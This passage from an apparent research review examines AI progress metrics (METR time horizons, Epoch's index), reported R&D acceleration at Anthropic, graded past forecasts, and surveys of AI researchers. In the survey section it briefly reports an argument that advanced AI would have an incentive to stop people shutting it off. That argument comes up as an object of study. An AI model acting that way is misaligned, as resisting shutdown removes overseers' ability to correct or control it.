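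METR also ran short of tasks that the best models failed. Fitting the curve requires both successes and failures around the 50% point, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, describes the effect in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

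Longer tasks alone would not fix this, because much long work produces results that no program can check. METR included some work of this kind in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models heavily by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in programming and mathematics but hard when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

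Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. METR's results cannot settle this because they measure performance at only one point in time. The test of designing evaluations is especially uninformative about the rate of improvement, because when every model scores zero, there is no trend to extrapolate. Researchers had the same problem when they tried to predict the performance of large models from small ones.

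### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test takers together.

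Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that could do three-minute tasks therefore needed only a modest improvement to reach 30 minutes, and a much bigger one to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Both steps are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart. On tasks held back from the fit, the new curve predicted success better than a straight line by all twelve measures the statisticians tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

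This weakens strong conclusions about the years around GPT-4, when horizons were passing through the flat stretch, but it barely affects the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's underlying ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the result, the points almost coincided with METR's (R² = 0.996).

Their warning about longer tasks matters more for forecasts. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising with task length at the same rate beyond the present range. If tasks between a day and a week long were another range where difficulty barely rises, measured time horizons would leap with little change in ability, whereas if difficulty rose steeply there, progress would appear to stall. Human time is also a worse guide to difficulty for AI in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between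 human time and AI success in understanding video, and that Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of paid work.

ErnestScribbler (2026) checked the human task times for errors in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. It allowed for failed human attempts, averages based on very few people and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

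The contrast makes sense because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible source of such an error, which is that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks. Only METR has the data to test this. If it happened, those people would have finished sooner than typical professionals, so METR would have understated the length of its longest tasks, and the true growth would be faster than the published figure.

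The formula used to estimate a time horizon seems to matter less than the choice of tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems and compared it with a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time a task takes humans. Both methods ranked the models similarly and gave similar horizons. The paper warns against treating a horizon as a fixed property of the model, because it depends on who sets the human baseline and which tasks are included.

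### Epoch AI's index and work inside the companies

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, addresses the shortage of hard tasks differently. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, also using item-response theory. Epoch can compare two models tested on different benchmarks through other models tested on both, so it can add harder benchmarks as the old ones become too easy. However, Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index's units have no meaning outside the index. A ten-point gain is progress, but nobody can say how many hours of work it corresponds to, or whether it is as large as the previous ten-point gain.

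In December 2025, Epoch reported that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. This agrees with the steeper time-horizon trend, but the two findings are not fully independent because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) criticizes these charts by comparing them with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI's performance on their own staff's work. He converts models' scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons at 80% reliability. The resulting horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, he calculates a horizon of 26.7 hours. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an OpenAI figure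 of about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's chart implies.

METR itself has described part of this gap. Its tasks are cleaner than real work, and AI did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Naam also lists three objections from critics: Epoch's index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some internal tasks may be impossible.

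Impossible tasks could make the measured horizon much shorter. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of the requests that employees make. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an AI would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With the curve used earlier (α = 4.2, β = 0.6), this stricter standard cuts the horizon from 26 minutes to 5. But a fixed share of impossible tasks lowers every model's horizon by the same factor without changing the growth rate, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI's figure grew slowly. Four months is a short time over which to judge a growth rate, but if the slow growth continues, it will be the more serious half of Naam's argument.

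Epoch's own staff found a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch's index, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

If AI is now speeding up AI research, as the feedback argument predicts, the effect should appear first inside AI companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic let METR interview staff and see internal benchmark scores, figures on training and compute, and forecasts for a future model. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck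 that would stop the pace from rising further.

The comparison period starts at almost the same time as the speed-up in Epoch's index. If both findings are right, Anthropic has accelerated from an already fast pace.

Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions and describe where the redactions fell. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it. Mowshowitz remarks that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to take the result seriously.

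The public part of the case rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The released models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with the same slope before and after. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores keep rising steeply after the jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

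These readings are hard to tell apart. dprkay puts the steeper trend at 29 points a year. If that is twice the earlier pace, a slope 1.63 times the earlier one would be about 24 points a year, and after another year the two forecasts would differ by only five points, or roughly two months of progress. They differ more in what they imply about the cause. A one-off jump could come from training a bigger model, in which case AI's help with research would explain less of the gain.

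METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot attempt to measure directly how much AI helps with a research task. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, also from Anthropic. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence of causation than any trend line. But AI is well suited to narrow tasks with easily measured results, like this one, and a laboratory that spends much of its time waiting for experiments would not speed up by as much.

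Naam complains that Anthropic has not released internal data as detailed as OpenAI's, which Google is starting to match. Without it, outsiders cannot compare the three companies on the same measure. The short horizons he reports for OpenAI and Google do not contradict METR's estimate, because AI could speed up research a good deal while handling only small pieces of it.

### Extending a line whose slope has changed

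These trends are still of some use for short-term forecasts. If Opus 4.6's horizon was exactly 12 hours, the best model a year later should have a horizon of about 39 hours at the slower doubling time and 121 at the faster one. Allowing for the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon widens the range to 17–665 hours, or about two days to four months of full-time work. Combining the extremes this way overstates the uncertainty, but a planner who needs to know whether AI will handle month-long projects by then would not get a clear answer.

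It also takes time to detect a change in the growth rate. Over six months, a time horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 if it doubles every seven months and by a factor of 3.2 if it doubles every 3.6 months. The confidence interval for a typical recent model is wider than the difference between those two results, so forecasters need several new models, and usually most of a year, before they can say that growth has sped up. At the faster rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

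How long a new growth rate will last depends on why the rate changed, which is hard to tell from the charts because different causes can produce the same line up to now. Suppose developers got faster growth by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for successful answers. Growth should then slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute budget, because little is left to move. If the extra speed came from AI doing more of the research, growth could continue at the new rate or speed up.

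A saturated test can still establish a minimum for a model's capability. If a model completes nearly every task in a collection that extends to 16 hours, its horizon on such tasks is at least about that long, though nobody can tell whether it is 20 hours or 60. This is enough for a safety rule whose threshold lies within the test's range. For a higher threshold, evaluators have to build harder tasks before models reach it. METR's first collection needed replacing in less than a year.

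## Forecasts checked against what happened

Many people have published dated forecasts about AI, and enough of those dates have passed to check how accurate the forecasts were. Most forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, and AI reached some scores years earlier than predicted. Forecasts about the economy were more accurate, though several company leaders promised too much too soon.

### Tournaments from 2019 to 2022

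In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in compute and in the number of relevant publications. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance. AI also seems to have been unusually hard to predict. In Prieto's analysis, the final forecasts scored 0.70 on average, compared with 2.17 for all questions with numerical answers on the site (higher is better).

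In a tournament that Steinhardt organised in 2021, forecasters expected an MMLU score of 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%. They were much further off on MATH, a benchmark of competition maths problems, where they expected the best score to reach about 13% by the middle of 2022 and it reached about 50%.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed in 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and climate change. The others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four concerned AI benchmarks or competitions, and these are the probabilities that participants had given to what happened:

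| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so the superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

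Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, though still not clearly better than extending the trend.

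The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, so short-run accuracy was little help in deciding whose long-run views to trust.

### The olympiad bet

The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky was about the same gold medal. In February 2022, Christiano set out the terms for the olympiads of 2022 to 2025 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at any of them, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano had started below 4% and raised his figure after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes him as giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years.

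In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to OpenAI, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also reached gold-medal standard, with 35 points out of 42.

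Yudkowsky and Christiano had left the deadline somewhat unclear. According to the market's page, Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the olympiad took place. A first success in the autumn would have met only the later deadline.

Christiano had said that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit for winning, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for an AI winning gold, log<sub>2</sub>(0.16/0.08) = 1. An observer should therefore double the weight they give to Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Someone who had thought Christiano three times as likely to be right about AI in general should now think him one and a half times as likely. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only log<sub>2</sub>(0.92/0.84), or 0.13 bits, because both men had thought that outcome likely.

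One bit is modest evidence, and Yudkowsky had not committed to more than a one-in-six chance. The result is more informative about forecasters in general, since Christiano's 8% was close to the domain experts' 8.6% in the tournament. Christiano had also written beforehand that an AI gold medal would be a fairly significant sign of faster progress. He thought it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

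### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts ran large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). The 2023 survey drew 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Their combined answers gave at least a 50% chance that AI would reach several milestones by 2028.

The dates depend heavily on how AI Impacts asked for them. It asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of being reached, and the other half for the chance of reaching it by a given year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw 2023 answers for high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents asked for a year typically said 20 years for a 50% chance. Those asked for a probability typically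 said 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40.

Defining the milestone differently moved the date further still. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2110. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a gap of 63 years is hard to justify. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping some jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines could do everything better, or may not have thought the questions through. Adamczewski also found that respondents disagreed widely. Among those asked when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years.

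These are weak grounds for relying on any single date, but the surveys also asked about narrower tasks, and we can check those forecasts. In 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. A year later they said 2025. As 80,000 Hours points out, AI could arguably do it in 2023 and certainly could by 2024. Between the two surveys, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier.

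The largest known miss concerns mathematics. For its fourth survey, AI Impacts questioned more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. Their examples of such problems included the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which a mathematics institute offered a million dollars each. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

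A forecast with a median of 2054 still leaves some chance of 2026. If someone thinks a breakthrough is equally likely in any year until it comes, and gives it an even chance of arriving within 30 years, they give it about a 4% chance of arriving within the first 21 months. The researchers would therefore have been very surprised, though the 28-year gap overstates how wrong they were.

Other forecasters came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. In 2025, experts on another panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Todd had given 7% by December 2027. He credits only a few people with predicting the progress in mathematics, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who made his forecast in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

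The wording of a question also affects when anyone can score it. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so the question can stay open long after the mathematics is done. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, though from only 17 people.

### Forecasts made since late 2024

The most accurate group of forecasters so far already expected fast progress. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, who answered between 30 November and 20 January. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI scored their answers in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

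The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, has a more balanced membership. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, it includes more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters. A sample of the public answers the same questions. Todd joined in August 2025 and has published his own results. The table collects some of these forecasts.

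| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents, winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | RE-Bench (machine learning research), end of 2025, where 1 is an expert's score | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest respondents | OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
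| AI Digest respondents | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Todd, on the LEAP panel | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, on the LEAP panel | LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
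| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The AI Digest respondents forecast benchmark scores well, although their near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly due to lucky timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3 had already beaten, a year early, the median forecast of those who answered before the announcement. The respondents' largest benchmark error was on a computer security test, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

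Todd was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, but he expected a lower FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 than the AI Digest respondents had expected a year earlier. Models exceeded his forecast within months. In LEAP's first surveys, only 23% of the experts expected AI to have nearly solved FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

Forecasts of time horizons lagged behind a trend that the forecasters could see. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed, and its horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes nearly matched the forecasts for the end of the year. Asked when a model would reach eight hours at the same reliability, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037.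 Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, growing from 1.5 hours to eight would take about 17 months, until autumn 2027. The experts therefore expected growth to fall well below its long-run rate.

Todd's scores show the same ranking as the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it.

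### What LEAP's numbers mean

LEAP asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios, in December 2030, as the best match for reality. Their forecast for the "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks, was 23%. This became LEAP's best-known early result, stated as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the experts had not given that probability. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal showed why a predicted share of votes is different from a probability.

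Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". A second sees a 20% chance that 75% will choose it and an 80% chance that 10% will, which also averages 23%. Both experts write down 23%, although only the second thinks most of the panel might choose "rapid".

An earlier critic had raised this problem and had also pointed out that a scenario can be the best match for an outcome without fitting it well. Even a true probability that "rapid" will be the best match would therefore not be the probability that everything in its description will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted both points and changed the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

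Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, made a similar complaint in 2026 about a question on when AI would match them at forecasting. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company objects that the institute's blog post made the superforecasters sound "bullish", while the full report was more nuanced. Neither dispute affects the questions about benchmarks and revenue, which have numerical answers that anyone can check.

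### Forecasts that their authors had to revise

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast what METR's time horizon at 50% reliability would be at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. She gave a 60% chance that the horizon would fall between about 15 and 40 hours.

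Within weeks Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. She distrusted the exact figure, but of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. In March she wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

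Her revision may have gone too far. By November, models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached a working week, or about 40 hours, which is the top of her January range and well short of 100. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made a larger and more detailed set of predictions. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people during 2027. In February 2026, two of its writers scored its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026). They compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario. A pace of 65% means a change that took 13 months in the scenario took 20 in reality.

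They put the overall pace at about 65%, and raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in. The individual results varied widely:

- **Revenue** was slightly ahead. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, against a predicted $18 billion.
- **SWE-bench Verified** was far behind. The scenario had the record rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, and it reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
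- **Time horizons** were either on pace or well behind. They moved at 1.04 times the speed of a typical run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the curve they had published, which contained an error.
- **AI's contribution to research** was behind, mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start.

The overall grade depends on how one combines the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in February, but they thought this a worse measure. They graded their own work, although they published the spreadsheet.

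Their forecasts of what comes next have changed a good deal. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates coding was 2029, two years later than in the scenario. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. It also shortened the estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence.

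METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up came less than three months later. The forecasters calculated that progress was now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 had been less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that can replace a leading company's whole human research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given this an even chance of happening before 2029.

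On this measure, actual progress was about five months ahead of the scenario, even though other quantities had been behind it in July. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave an even chance by February 2027. That model had just failed badly on the same quantity, so the February 2027 date deserves less trust. The whole revision also depends on METR's estimate, which outsiders cannot properly check.

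### Forecasts that were too fast, and some that held

The best-known forecast that came true too slowly, if at all, is that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within about five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. It also lists three misses by company leaders for 2025:

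- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce.

Of the five forecasts that the site had settled by September 2026, only the olympiad medal had come true.

This sample is too small to give a success rate, and the site picks what it calls the loudest predictions, which are likely to be extreme. Todd judges the company leaders less harshly, and thinks anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. A forecaster who is regularly a year early may be more useful for planning than one who is regularly several years late.

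Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or gross domestic product (GDP) by 2026, and there has been none. In March 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. The outcome fits Narayanan's view that organisations change more slowly than laboratories do. But the prediction was fairly safe, because GDP and employment rarely move far in 18 months, and simply assuming no change would have produced the same forecast.

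Forecasts of other effects outside the laboratory erred in both directions. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. They underestimated revenue by almost a factor of two, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents assumed it would at most triple in a year. Epoch AI calculates that tripling would have given $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion.

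Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI becomes more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. The survey mostly supports him, though the revenue figures count against his view, because customers paid for these systems much sooner than even the survey's unusually optimistic respondents expected.

### Why the forecasts were too low

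Todd attributes many of his errors to picking numbers halfway between two trends, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the earlier rate. Cotra did much the same. If the slower trend implies a horizon of 16 hours in a year's time and the faster one implies 50, a forecaster who picks the geometric mean, about 28 hours, will be wrong by a factor of about 1.8 whichever trend continues.

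Forecasting something between the two trends was reasonable when nobody could tell them apart, but it becomes a mistake once the evidence has come in. Some forecasters seem to have made this mistake. 80,000 Hours notes that between early 2025 and February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus delayed their median date for AGI by two years, to 2033. By then, Epoch AI had reported that progress since 2024 was nearly twice as fast as before.

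A second error came from misreading percentages. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every half-year gives a forecast of 12% after two more years, while doubling the score every half-year gives 64%. The first few models' scores on a new and difficult test look almost flat, and people usually make their forecasts at this stage.

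Scores cannot keep doubling past 100%, so the same habit can later produce the opposite mistake. Some AI Digest respondents expected SWE-bench scores to rise sharply because they thought the scores had reached the steep part of an S-curve. The scores were already at 72%, where an S-curve is starting to flatten. This probably explains only part of the mistake, since Epoch AI found that the models it had tested could together solve 87% of the problems and was puzzled that no single model had come closer to 90%.

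Todd's third reason applies to mathematics. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. He could not have learned the size of that gap from benchmark scores. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same problem when they discuss knowing how high a line on a graph will be without knowing what abilities will come with it. In this case, the problem made forecasters too cautious.

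### Which questions people ask

How accurate forecasts appear depends on which questions are chosen. Prieto would have found that people underestimate AI if he had looked only at benchmarks, and that they overestimate it if he had looked only at compute and publications. Researchers build benchmarks around tasks that current models fail but that seem within reach, and a record score can never fall. A forecaster who expects too much also has less room to be wrong when the record is already close to the maximum score.

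Forecasts that were too slow are over-represented among the long-range forecasts that have already been settled. If someone forecasts that AI will do something in 2054, an early success can prove the forecast too slow as soon as 2026, but nobody can prove it too fast until after 2054. Questions with a fixed date, such as a score at the end of 2025, don't have this bias, and forecasters underestimated the results on many of those as well.

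The misses are also correlated. Suppose that in early 2025 a forecaster gave the faster trend a 40% chance and made twenty predictions that all assumed something close to the slower one. By that estimate, there was a 40% chance that nearly all twenty would be too low. Twenty such misses give little more evidence of bias than one, and one miss at those odds is no sign of bias. Todd's comparison covers 18 months in which progress was fast almost everywhere, so on its own it cannot show that the superforecasters reasoned badly.

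The older tournaments make bias a more likely explanation, at least for benchmarks. Different groups underestimated scores on the questions from 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2025, even though the later groups could have learned from the earlier ones. The AI Digest respondents did better, but they already expected fast progress and would have forecast badly if it had slowed. Even among them, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast no better than the rest.

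The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the domain experts gave it 9%.

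## What surveys and interviews show about researchers' attention to long-run risk

Forecasts of when AI will match people are a poor guide to how much the forecasters think about catastrophe. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2040 might never consider what could go wrong, while one who expects it after 2100 might think about the dangers every week. Since 2022, several groups have asked AI researchers about the risks directly, but their questions were very different, and the share of researchers who appear worried ranges from 3% to about half.

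### Current progress as a reason not to worry

In February and March 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stanford postdoctoral researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Gates selected 92 of them from researchers with 2021 papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and chose the other five on recommendation. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes how Gates conducted 11 of the interviews, including those with the five recommended researchers. Gates contacted these 11 people by cold email, paid them, and spoke to each for 40 to 60 minutes.

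Gates asked researchers when people would build advanced AI, without defining it precisely, and then presented two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

At some point in the conversation, 75% of the researchers said that people would eventually build advanced AI. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% in more than 200 years, while 28% gave a very wide range (some gave more than one answer). Another 22% said it would never happen, most often because they could not see it happening based on current progress in AI.

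The researchers who gave this reason were extrapolating from what they could see. Erdil warns against this kind of reasoning for tasks that AI cannot yet do. Their answers are some evidence that watching AI improve slowly can make a distant possibility seem unreal. But people's stated reasons are not always what convinced them, and many of these researchers did not hold the view firmly. Of the 30 people who said that advanced AI would never arrive, nine later gave a date for it in the same conversation, and two of those dates were less than 50 years away.

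The researchers were fairly evenly split on both arguments about danger. Several common objections assumed there would be warning. Some researchers thought people would test AI systems and catch any problems before release, and others thought the problems would be solved in the normal course of development. Some who did not want to work on such problems said they would first need to see examples in existing systems.

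Field's later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), covers similar doubts because its statements come from objections that researchers raised in 42 of Gates's interviews. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses (about 10%). The survey defined AGI as AI that does better research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with four of the nine statements, and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

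| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

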